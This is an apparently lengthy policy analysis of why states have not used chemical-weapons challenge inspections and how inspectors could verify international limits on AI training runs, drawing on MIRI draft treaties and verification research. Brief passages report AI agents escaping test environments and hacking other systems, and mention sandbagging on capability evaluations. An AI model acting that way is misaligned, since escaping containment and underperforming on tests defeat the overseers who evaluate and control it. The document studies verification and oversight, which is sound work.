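The need for secrecy could explain American caution over Sudan, but not why other governments have not used the public evidence. They could cite the journalists' findings without exposing any informants. Harding (2026), in *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used*, reports that former investigators consider the case over the al-Jaili refinery "very strong" but circumstantial.

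### Retaliation

A state that requests an inspection may soon face one itself. This risk matters most to countries with many secret sites, above all the United States, whose military wanted to use the full waiting period in 2002. This explanation fits the Iranian case fairly well, since Iran could have responded by requesting an inspection of an American base.

Greengarden proposes that several states make the request together, so that no single one attracts the blame. This is sensible, but he also expects the Executive Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous, and here he overlooks how hard the voting rule makes it to stop any inspection. Blocking a Syrian request would take 31 votes, the same number Syria's allies would have needed to block an American one. Britain's side had mustered about half that many against Russia's proposal after the Salisbury poisoning.

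Fear of retaliation is a less convincing explanation for Britain, which had spent years practising how to receive inspectors at its military sites. It is also hard to see what Cuba had to fear from being inspected. Cuba had accused the United States before other governments over the insects in its potato fields, and the United States has no veto at the OPCW. Cuba's case about Guantanamo may have been weak, since little of its evidence seems to be public, or the accusation may have served its purpose without an inspection.

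### Friends in the Council

The accused state's allies can do little to stop an inspection. Greengarden counted twelve Council members, including the United States, that would probably have supported a request against Syria in 2018, enough to defeat an attempt to block it.

A challenged state's allies can still make a request unpleasant. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust all consultations before it asks for a challenge inspection. The European Union replied that an earlier draft said members "shall make every effort" to clarify a concern first, and that the negotiators weakened this to "should, whenever possible". The EU has the better argument, but a requesting state would have to expect this dispute to take up much of the first day.

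Allies' support matters more after an inspection than before it. Donald Mahley, the State Department official responsible for American implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, said in a February 2008 interview that other countries had failed to react to "fairly compelling evidence" in earlier disputes over treaty compliance (Arms Control Association, *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference*, 2008). Washington therefore had to consider whether they would act effectively after a challenge inspection.

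The Syrian record partly supports him. Russia's veto ended one investigative body, but Russia could not prevent the OPCW's members from suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021. An accusing state can get the OPCW to impose a penalty over a great power's objections, though it may have to wait years.

Sudan appears to have less protection than Syria had. The news agency Inter Press Service reports that on 24 November 2026 the OPCW's members approved a list of African members for the Executive Council from May 2027 that does not include Sudan. Rwanda also lost its place, so ordinary rotation may explain part of the change. Either way, support from other states is not a strong explanation for why no one has requested a challenge inspection in Sudan.

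### Substitutes and cost

Governments usually have another option that gives them most of what they want. After Salisbury, Britain mainly needed independent confirmation of the nerve agent, and a technical assistance visit provided it within weeks. In Syria, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission was already at work. The Sudan case suggests that domestic law can also provide an alternative, since the 1991 act gives American officials a procedure for moving from accusation to penalty without persuading the Council.

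These substitutes serve different purposes, and none of them gets inspectors into a suspected weapons plant against its government's will. Their availability explains why an accuser tries them first, but not why it doesn't go on to request an inspection. In Sudan's case, a request would be an easy way to test the government's offer to cooperate, which Asharq Al-Awsat reported in July 2026.

A lack of money explains why states leave these procedures unused better now than it once did. In the scenario for the 2002 workshop, the OPCW had 200 inspectors. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha 2021) puts the number at about 100, so the largest team that the organisation once expected to send would take half of them. The United States, whose arrears caused most of the present budget crisis, has also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical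 weapons (Koblentz). But no such crisis existed for most of the past 29 years. Cost was not decisive in April 2018 either, when the coalition fired 76 missiles at a single Syrian research centre, at far greater expense than sending 30 inspectors there.

### Inspectors instead of missiles

That research centre, at Barzah near Damascus, is central to Greengarden's argument. He reasons that if the coalition knew enough to bomb it, it could have requested an inspection. The OPCW had already inspected the centre. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year, with unfettered access. Syria learned on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would come ten days later, then postponed the visit for security reasons. It let them in on 25 February, but they did not see every area. Another inspection in November 2017 found no chemicals on the treaty's lists and no prohibited activity.

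Greengarden suspects that Syria used the five weeks' notice to hide something, perhaps chlorine. A challenge inspection would have cut that notice to days, put inspectors at the gates and let an American observer watch them work.

He is right that the earlier inspections had been slow and incomplete, but his proposal has several difficulties as a plan for April 2018, including timing. If the United States had filed its request the morning after the attack on Douma and the inspectors had landed on 9 April, Syria could have kept them outside the site until about 14 April, the day of the air strikes. The final report would have been due in mid-May. The three governments wanted to punish the attack quickly and discourage another, which an inspection could not have done.

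Barzah was also a poor place to look. US officials believed that much of Syria's stock was elsewhere, some of it in schools and apartment buildings. Finding chlorine at a supposed pharmaceutical research site would have proved little, because the drug industry uses it too. The most likely result was a third report without evidence of a violation, which Syria would have quoted for years.

*Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency, describes undeclared weapons that confirm the suspicion but do not make Barzah a better choice. A state requesting an inspection in 2018 would have had to pick the right place from more than 100 possible sites.

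Greengarden's argument is stronger as a criticism of the bombing. The coalition destroyed buildings that inspectors had visited twice without finding a violation, and it gave other governments no new evidence to justify the strikes. He also thought in 2019 that it was not too late to request a challenge inspection, since less fighting would make sites easier to reach and traces of chemical agents can last for years. A request then would have been better timed than one in the week after Douma, because nobody was waiting for the result before deciding on air strikes.

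### The price of a clean report

Mahley's main explanation in 2008 was the risk of inspecting the wrong place. If the United States made that mistake, the accused country would claim that it had been "exonerated by the international community", even if it still had the weapons. This is the most direct evidence available of why a government held back. An official may prefer this explanation to admitting that the intelligence was thin, but the explanation fits the Iranian and Syrian cases, where the accuser was confident about the programme and much less sure of the location.

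The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that another is violating the treaty. An inspection would prove a real violation 30 per cent of the time and would never produce false proof against an innocent state. The chance of proof is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 per cent.

In the other 76 per cent of cases, the inspectors find no proof. The accused state is guilty in 56 of those 76 (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) and innocent in 20. After a clean report, the accuser should therefore still be 56/76, or about 74 per cent, sure of a violation. The report is weak evidence of innocence because this inspection misses most violations, but many governments will treat it as an acquittal.

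Suppose the requesting state gains 10 points if an inspection finds proof and loses 5 if the inspection appears to clear the accused state. With a 24% chance of proof and a 76% chance of apparent acquittal, the request has an expected value of 0.24 × 10 − 0.76 × 5, or −1.4 points, even though the accusation is probably right.

| | Chance of proof | Justified belief after a clean report | Value of the request |
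|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 24% | 74% | −1.4 |
| Inspection proves half of real violations | 40% | 67% | +1.0 |
| Clean report costs 2 points, not 5 | 24% | 74% | +0.9 |

The request becomes worthwhile if the chance of detecting a violation rises from 30 to about 42 per cent, or if the loss from a clean report falls from 5 points to about 3. If other governments read the report correctly, their belief that a violation occurred would drop by 6 percentage points instead of 80. If the loss shrank in proportion, to about 0.4 points, the request would be worth 2.1 points.

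Mahley's doubts about other governments also affect this calculation. If those governments would do little even with proof, so that proof is worth only 5 points, the chance of detection would have to reach about 63 per cent.

Detection is hard to improve because it depends mostly on knowing which building to search and getting there before anyone removes the evidence. Reducing the political damage to a government that requests an inspection and finds nothing looks more promising. Tucker suggested starting with small questions, such as whether a country should have declared a particular plant. Nobody loses much face if the answer is no. But the experts at his 2002 workshop warned against using a challenge inspection for a trivial violation, and they struggled to think of a first case that was serious enough but carried little political risk. They would have liked one or two inspections a year.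 In Europe, frequent requests made inspections unremarkable, and governments could also find nothing without embarrassment.

Greengarden's answer to a clean report is to request another inspection, since the treaty sets no limit on requests. Two independent inspections would raise the chance of proof to 41 per cent, and two clean reports should still leave the accuser 66 per cent sure of a violation. In practice the second inspection would be less useful, because a team that doesn't know where to look the first time may not know the second time either. The accused state would also have a better argument that the accuser was abusing its right to request inspections.

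The calculation leaves out the result that experts consider most likely, in which the inspectors prove nothing but meet a suspicious refusal. If guilty states that escape proof refuse to open an important building half the time, and innocent states refuse one time in ten, a refusal should raise the accuser's belief that the state is guilty from 80 to 93 per cent, while full cooperation without proof should lower it to 61 per cent. Refusals would happen in 30 per cent of inspections, more often than proof. A government that expects others to take refusals seriously therefore has a much better reason to request an inspection.

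### Deterrence or disuse

Mahley also called the challenge inspection "a very important deterrent element" of the treaty. On this view, it deters even when no one requests it, because a government hiding nerve agent can never rule out a visit. H. R. Naidu Gade, a former chief inspector at the OPCW, was more optimistic still, writing in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (2013) that the absence of requests "only reflects the mutual confidence and trust" between members. That is difficult to believe, because by then the United States had accused Iran for years and in 2005 had also raised concerns about China, Russia and Sudan.

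Other observers think disuse has done damage. Oliver Meier argued in his introduction to the Arms Control Association collection that accusations harm the treaty's credibility when states do not pursue them through challenge inspections. Bertha adds that expectations for the first inspection grow with every year of waiting. She worries most that a request meant to confirm an obvious breach will end without a clear conclusion.

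The lack of requests for challenge inspections can't show whether the threat of one deters violations, since we would expect none either way. The threat did not stop one determined government, Syria's. But a state that abandoned a weapons programme because it feared inspectors would leave no trace in the OPCW's records, so the visible cases make deterrence look less effective than it is.

Better evidence of whether unused challenge inspections affect cheating would come from how governments with something to hide behaved. The thousands of pages found with Assad's weapons may contain some. If his officials rehearsed for a short-notice inspection, or kept stocks small and mobile in case of one, the procedure made cheating harder even though nobody used it. If they worried about satellites and defectors but never mentioned challenge inspections, the procedure probably had little effect on them.

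Many members had still not designated a point of entry for inspectors in 2025, which suggests that they do not expect an inspection soon. Most of them are presumably innocent and have little reason to hurry, so the delay is better evidence of what members generally expect than of whether violators are deterred. A first request for a challenge inspection would be more informative. If an unusual number of governments corrected their declarations in the following months, it would mean that they had stopped taking the threat of inspection seriously before the request.

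## What inspectors could establish in a dispute over AI

Suppose governments have agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, and one suspects another of carrying out a forbidden run at a particular data centre. Computation leaves no residue for a laboratory to test, so inspectors would have to rely on evidence from hardware, records and people.

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. Computers feed the model huge amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers do this on AI chips, which are specialised processors that perform many simple calculations in parallel. The same chips also run finished models for users, which is called inference. A hall full of AI chips may therefore have a lawful use, as a tank of chlorine does at a waterworks.

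*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Members must declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and accept continuous monitoring there. They must also open a suspected site within 24 hours.

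### Ten thousand chips for 28 hours

The draft's notes assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. An H100 performs about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations a second at full speed, so at half speed it manages 989 trillion. Ten thousand of them manage 9.89 × 10¹⁸, and the time they need to reach the limit is

10²⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 101,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

The 10,000 chips could complete three forbidden runs and most of a fourth in the 108 hours that a state may keep chemical inspectors waiting. A site with about 12,000 chips could complete one run even in the MIRI draft's 24 hours.

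Faster access would help less than these figures suggest. An operator who hears that inspectors are coming can save the partly trained model, stop the training run, and resume it after they leave. If the run has already finished, inspectors cannot catch it in progress, however quickly they arrive. Someone could also take the finished model off the site on a portable drive in a private car, which inspectors would have no right to search under the rules for chemical inspections. The chips are much harder to remove, since 10,000 of them fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on evidence that remains after the run ends.

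The 28-hour figure also depends on MIRI's low limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. The same 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach that. A higher limit gives inspectors more time, but it also permits much more powerful models.

### Buildings and power seen from above

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and must remove nearly all of it as heat. That usually takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites use cooling equipment that many ordinary buildings also have.

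| H100 chips | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Visible cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s and much harder to find below that. They rely on one analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may detect smaller sites than the classifier did. But a government that tried to hide a site might make it harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

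A thousand chips are a serious problem because they could exceed the limit in 12 days, in a building that looks unremarkable from above. The draft also sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, which a thousand chips would reach in 28 hours. Several such sites could share one large training run, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this could be done with clusters of around 5,000 chips.

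Satellite images stay in archives for years and reveal nothing that a rival could not already photograph. But they can't show whether a building uses its electricity for AI or for something else, such as mining cryptocurrency. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some drawing up to 500 megawatts.

### Chip counts and serial numbers

Inspectors who get inside will know at once whether they are in a data centre. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s is a violation whatever it was used for. This makes fact-finding much easier, because inspectors need to establish only what hardware is present, not what it computed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, whether holding chlorine is a violation depends on its intended purpose.

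At a declared site, inspectors would compare the chips with a register of their types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, which members must update every 90 days. They could check a random sample rather than every chip. If 500 of 10,000 chips were unregistered, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. Registered chips missing from the site also matter, because they may be in use elsewhere. Counting chips reveals how much computing power a state has, which a military might want to hide, but it exposes no code or data.

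Any gaps in the register's first edition will limit its usefulness. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

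The cables between chips are also worth inspecting because, with current methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run one. Fast connections between thousands of chips show that a site could host a large training run, but not that it has done so.

### Power and network records

During training, chips pause to exchange results, typically about once a second, so the site's power use falls and rises at the same pace. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's electricity supply could detect this pattern. In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Some disguised runs went undetected for short periods, but a full day of readings was enough to detect most of them. In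 small tests, the best disguise made training much more expensive.

One false alarm per hundred five-minute readings would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, so inspectors would have to judge the site on its readings over a longer period. They would also need to rule out other kinds of computing with a similar rhythm. Nobody has yet tried the method at a real data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did use real measurements, and told training apart from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. But they clamped a probe to a single chip and took ten million readings a second, which requires much closer access than installing a meter at the edge of the site.

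The main difficulty for a challenge inspection is that someone has to record the power use as it happens. The method of Kimpson and colleagues needs at least two readings a second, far more than electricity billing requires. Inspectors who bring a meter after the run has ended can measure only what the operator chooses to run for them. Members would have to install secure meters in advance, which they can do only at sites they know about. Power readings at least reveal little confidential information, although their rhythm depends partly on the size of the model and how the operator divides up the work.

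Network traffic has the same drawback, and its contents are much more sensitive. Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the traffic physically. Each group of, say, 128 chips could have fast links within the group and only slow links to the outside. The slow links would be enough for answering users but not for joining a large training run. Inspectors could then check the equipment without reading any of the data.

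### Logs and re-runs

Operators could also use logs of their chips' activity to show that too little chip time was left over for a forbidden run. This is demanding at a large site. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 281,000 chip-hours, which is less than 4 per cent of the 7.2 million chip-hours that 10,000 chips provide in a 30-day month. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for more than 96 per cent of those chip-hours, including idle time and repairs. At a site with 1,000 chips, the run would take up 39 per cent of the month's chip-hours, so logs covering a little over 61 per cent would be enough.

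An operator can falsify a log, so inspectors would want to repeat some of the declared work and compare the results with the log. Suppose the operator has passed off a forbidden run as permitted work, making 4 per cent of the log false. If inspectors re-run 100 equal pieces of the log, chosen at random, they have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one false piece.

A small sample would therefore be enough, but re-running any of it takes the original code, data and model, which are the operator's most valuable secrets. The work would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The operator must also have kept the material, which an agreement could require. Missing files would then be suspicious, just as D.I.R.E.'s refusal to let anyone test its drums was.

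### Staff and whistleblowers

Inspectors could learn from staff what a run was for, which power readings don't show. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. He suggests copying the US securities regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Researchers also tend to write down their ideas and results, so inspectors with a search warrant might find these notes even if the logs are gone.

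People remember a project for years, but it is hard to limit what they reveal under questioning. Inspectors can agree not to look at a screen, but an engineer may give away an unrelated trade secret without noticing.

Inspectors may also have fewer people to interview. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. If each member of a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is over 99 per cent with a staff of 500 but about 18 per cent with a staff of 20.

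### Which checks are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how soon governments could use them. Cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring are usable now. Counters built into chips to record operations directly would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. In-person chip counts could begin almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the work by Scher and Thiergart.

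| Evidence | How long it lasts | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Years | Almost none | Usable now for large sites |
| Chip counts and serial numbers | Until someone moves the chips | Computing capacity | Usable now, with access |
| Power readings | Only if someone recorded them | Few | Rough monitoring now, detecting training still experimental |
| Workload logs | Until someone deletes them | Customers and activities | Partly available at cloud companies |
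| Re-running declared work | While the operator keeps code and data | Code, data and models | Needs a trusted data centre |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Years | Hard to limit | Usable now |

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that rules about computations in data centres are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues think an agreement could start sooner because they would accept cruder methods. Inspectors would be at the sites continuously, and the operator would have to switch off any chips whose use they couldn't determine. That would probably work, but it would be very expensive for companies with customers.

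A short-notice visit is most useful at an undeclared site, where finding the chips is enough to show a violation. At a declared site, a team without earlier readings or logs could learn little about a run that had already finished.

### Outside evaluators and resident auditors

AI companies already let some outsiders examine their work without any treaty. The non-profit METR has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and another evaluator, Apollo Research, has tested OpenAI's. Scher proposes going much further under an agreement, with full-time auditors inside the organisations best able to break the rules. The US nuclear regulator has similarly kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor already in the building could ask about a run while it was under way, which a team arriving at short notice often could not.

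If a company had the right to redact evidence that could help its competitors, auditors could still publish their conclusion that it had broken the limit, but readers would have to take that conclusion largely on trust. A government that suspects a rival of cheating would want to see the evidence. The OPCW's rule for challenge inspections would work better, because the Secretariat, rather than the inspected state, decides what to leave out of the report.

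The existing tests are weak evidence of how a company would treat inspectors it had reason to fear, because Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated with evaluators by choice and neither was responding to a hostile state's accusation.

### Testing for a capability

A laboratory can identify a nerve agent by its chemical structure. The AI capabilities that governments fear, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, are harder to test for. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting the number of operations used in training instead.

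Inspectors could test a finished model, but MIRI acknowledges that capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them. The operator might hand over a weaker model than the one in dispute. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability, as an open problem. Poor performance on a test is therefore much weaker evidence of compliance than a clean soil sample.

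A limit on the number of operations used in training becomes less effective as methods improve. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that better methods have cut the operations needed for a given capability by about two thirds a year. At that rate, a training run at today's limit would in three years produce a model that now takes 27 times as many operations. The draft therefore also restricts research, where inspection is weakest. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

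AI inspectors could prove that a state had 10,000 undeclared chips more easily than chemical inspectors could prove what a tank of chlorine was for. But a state could obey the treaty's limit on computing power and still build a dangerous model. Members could lower the limit as training methods improve, but a state that cheated would then need fewer chips, in buildings that are harder to find.

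## Institutional options for investigating disputed compliance with AI agreements

No international agreement limiting the development of advanced AI is in force, so governments have not yet had to investigate a breach of one. In February 2026 the UN announced its nominees for a scientific panel on how AI is changing people's lives, as Lennon reported in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026). That panel will assess the technology, not whether governments keep their promises. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

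Traditional arms control is now too weak to help much. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, note that New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February without a replacement. That spring, negotiators at the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cut all language on AI from their draft and still failed to agree on a final document. Shaw and colleagues want AI companies, governments and weapons experts to agree on restraint without waiting for treaties, and more than 100 people met in California in April to start that work. The effort could influence companies fairly soon, but it gives governments no way to check on a rival they suspect.

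### MIRI's two drafts

Two drafts from MIRI cover all five steps of an investigation. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "book draft"), is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligent AI. The second, an agreement by Scher and colleagues (the "paper draft"), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Both present their numbers as guesses, and the book draft adds that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

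Under either draft, any member with credible information can request a challenge inspection. The governing council can also act on analysis by the agency's own staff, who receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer's tip could therefore lead to an inspection without any government making an accusation, a route the Chemical Weapons Convention does not provide.

A member can also ask another for an explanation. The other state must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Even five days is long enough for several forbidden runs on 10,000 chips. Neither draft says clearly whether a member must ask for an explanation before requesting an inspection, and a final text should say that it need not.

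The drafts differ most in who can stop an inspection.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Book draft | Paper draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 41 members | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones | The United States and China, at first |
| An inspection goes ahead | Unless 31 members vote to stop it | If 8 members vote for it | If every member agrees |
| Fewest members that can block it | 31, without the accused | 8, including the accused | 1, which may be the accused |
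| Access | Up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive | 24 hours after the council's call | 24 hours after the council's call |
| Yearly limit on inspections in one state | None | 20 | 20 |

The council in the book draft has the same make-up as the Security Council but no vetoes, so neither Russia nor the United States could block an inspection alone. Abstentions would still count against a request. If the council split as the Security Council did over the Ukrainian laboratories, with two members in favour and ten abstaining, the request would fall six votes short. If it split as the OPCW's Council did over Salisbury, the accusing side would have about six of the eight votes it needed. The draft's voting rule should also be clarified, because one article requires a majority of the council and another requires only "a majority", with a quorum of ten, which might allow a request to pass with six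 votes.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, any council member can block a challenge inspection, even if it is the state accused. If the United States suspected a secret training run in China, China would have to agree to the inspection. The procedure would therefore be strong against every country except the two that lead in AI. Adding members to the council would weaken it further, since each would get its own veto. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model for challenge inspections, but their voting rule is close to the opposite of that treaty's.

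They would instead have the United States and China each run a separate verification effort, and the agreement's technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Inspectors from both countries would also have to be present and give written approval before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Each country would therefore already have its own inspectors at declared sites when a dispute began, and would not need to request access. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provides a precedent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. For a site that China had never declared, however, the United States would still depend on its satellites and spies.

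### Twenty-four hours, twenty inspections

The 24-hour limit starts only when the council calls for the inspection, and neither draft sets a deadline for that decision. An accused state on the council could so learn of the request on Monday, ask for more information until Friday and only then have to open the site within a day. An AI agreement could easily copy the chemical treaty's 12-hour limit on the Council's decision and its rule on withholding the exact location.

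The drafts are stricter about exits from the site. During the waiting period, officials may search any person or vehicle that leaves, which would make it hard to drive away with the finished model. But the operator could send the model out over the internet, so the drafts would also need a rule restricting the site's network connections.

Both the inspected and the requesting state must approve the inspectors. Withholding approval could become another way to refuse an inspection, unless states approve inspectors in advance. The drafts provide for lists of approved inspectors, which should solve most of the problem if a state can't strike names off after a request arrives.

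A limit of 20 inspections a year is far higher than the three in Europe's Vienna Document, and it might encourage states to treat inspections as routine. But it would be low for a broad search. If the H100s that Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought into China were split into groups of 1,000, they would fill 100 to 1,000 sites. Visiting them all at this rate would take five to 50 years, so inspectors would still need good intelligence about where to look. The council could raise the limit, but under the paper's draft, China or the United States could veto the increase.

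After an inspection, the inspectors tell the council only what is relevant to the agreement. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither draft guarantees every member a report. In the paper draft, the council at first consists of only the United States and China, so other governments might have to accept or reject a verdict without seeing the evidence. The same two countries would pay for the agency. American arrears have caused a budget crisis at the OPCW, and an agency with two contributors could lose much more of its funding if one stopped paying.

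The harshest provision in both drafts requires less agreement than an inspection does. A member with credible evidence of a forbidden project may take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, without the council's approval. It should normally try sanctions and similar measures first, and the action must be necessary and proportionate. Under the paper draft, China could veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre but not an attack on it. MIRI argues that waiting for a vote could be fatal if superintelligence is close. But the rule would encourage governments to attack before investigating, as the US-led coalition did in Syria. Except in a real emergency, a state should at least have to request an inspection before it attacks.

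The book draft removes the need for an accuser, and its quota reduces the stigma of being inspected, but it does not solve the problem of undecided governments. The paper draft requires no accusation to inspect declared sites. However, it allows a veto over inspections of secret sites in the two most important countries, whereas the chemical treaty has almost no veto.

### A commission of two

The council in the paper draft resembles the commissions that the United States and Russia used for their nuclear treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how these worked. Under the first START treaty, diplomats, officers and technical experts from both countries usually met several times a year, and either country could call a special session. They talked in confidence and decided by consensus. The two countries settled their disputes over the treaty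 through the commission and ordinary diplomacy.

Its successor under New START worked well until Russia stopped taking part. The two countries paused inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. The commission did not meet after October 2021. In January 2023 the US State Department formally accused Russia of non-compliance, and the next month Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could send inspectors to check.

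A private commission would remove much of the risk of making a challenge request. Other countries need not hear the accusation, so the accuser loses little if a visit finds nothing, and a government may share intelligence with one rival that it would not show to 41 council members. Retaliation also matters less when both sides inspect each other all the time. But there is no third party to break a deadlock. Such a commission is good at clearing up misunderstandings between governments that both want the agreement to last, but much less useful once one of them has decided to cheat.

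### Alarms and judges

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for inspections as part of a proposal for a new organisation with a worldwide monitoring network. The network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that operators volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites and go elsewhere at a member's request or after an anomaly in the data. The researchers argue that states don't use challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. Patrons are only part of the explanation, because governments also risk retaliation and losing face if inspectors find no violation. Automatic triggers would spare them both risks.

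The triggers would have to be very accurate, or inspectors would spend their time on false alarms. Suppose the network checks 500 innocent sites once a day each, for a total of 182,500 checks a year. To keep false alarms to 20 a year, only about one check in 9,000 could produce one. A few false alarms might be useful, because governments would get used to inspections that imply no guilt, but hundreds would exhaust the inspectors and make the hosts lose patience.

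A bigger weakness is that the network would provide the least information about the sites that matter most. A government hiding a data centre will not volunteer readings from it, and may also control the data on its electricity grid. Members could treat a missing or implausible feed as an anomaly, but only for sites they already know about. They would still need the right to request inspections elsewhere based on intelligence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI changes every six to 24 months, so the thresholds would also need frequent revision, and each revision would give a suspected state another chance to bargain.

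A court could also make the decision. Scher suggests international search warrants for properties, files and computers, possibly with approval from an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. Undecided governments would then not have to take sides, and a judge's reasoned order would be harder to dismiss as political than a vote. The idea has some precedent in the United States, which already expects to seek warrants when the owner of a private site refuses a chemical inspection. But a judge would want to see evidence, and an accuser might have to reveal more than the "concern" that the chemical treaty requires. The host could also delay appointing a judge indefinitely, so members should fill the post before any dispute arises.

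### Who inspects the companies?

Companies own most of the computing power that an agreement would cover, so a less direct approach is possible. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, by another state or an international body, from indirect verification, in which national regulators check companies and outsiders check the regulators. International bodies for civil aviation, shipping and finance already do something similar. In a variant called peer certification, states send groups of experts to assess one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do with rules on money laundering. Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer the indirect approach because it protects their secrets, and suspicious states to prefer the direct one because it provides more reliable information. They take no position on whether an international institution is desirable.

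Indirect checks would largely remove the stigma and the risk to secrets, since every member would go through the same review. They would be a sensible way to catch a company that breaks the rules without its government's knowledge. They would not address cases where the government itself is cheating or has told its regulator to ignore violations.

The European Union provides a regional comparison. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies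 had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

These powers are stronger in practice than anything the OPCW has used against a suspected government. The Commission can open a case against an American company without the US government's permission, and the company has European sales to lose. A military data centre has no such sales, so the Commission would lack that leverage over it. An international agency could learn from the Commission's work how to examine models and handle trade secrets, but not how a government would respond to inspectors.

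### A roster or an invitation

The UN could build an AI version of the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which would be cheap and not subject to a Security Council veto. The existing mechanism covers only the use of weapons, and an AI equivalent would suit similar cases, such as when a country believes an AI system attacked its power grid. That country would have the evidence and a reason to let investigators in. The mechanism would be less suited to investigating a forbidden training run, which has no obvious victim and leaves all the evidence with the suspect.

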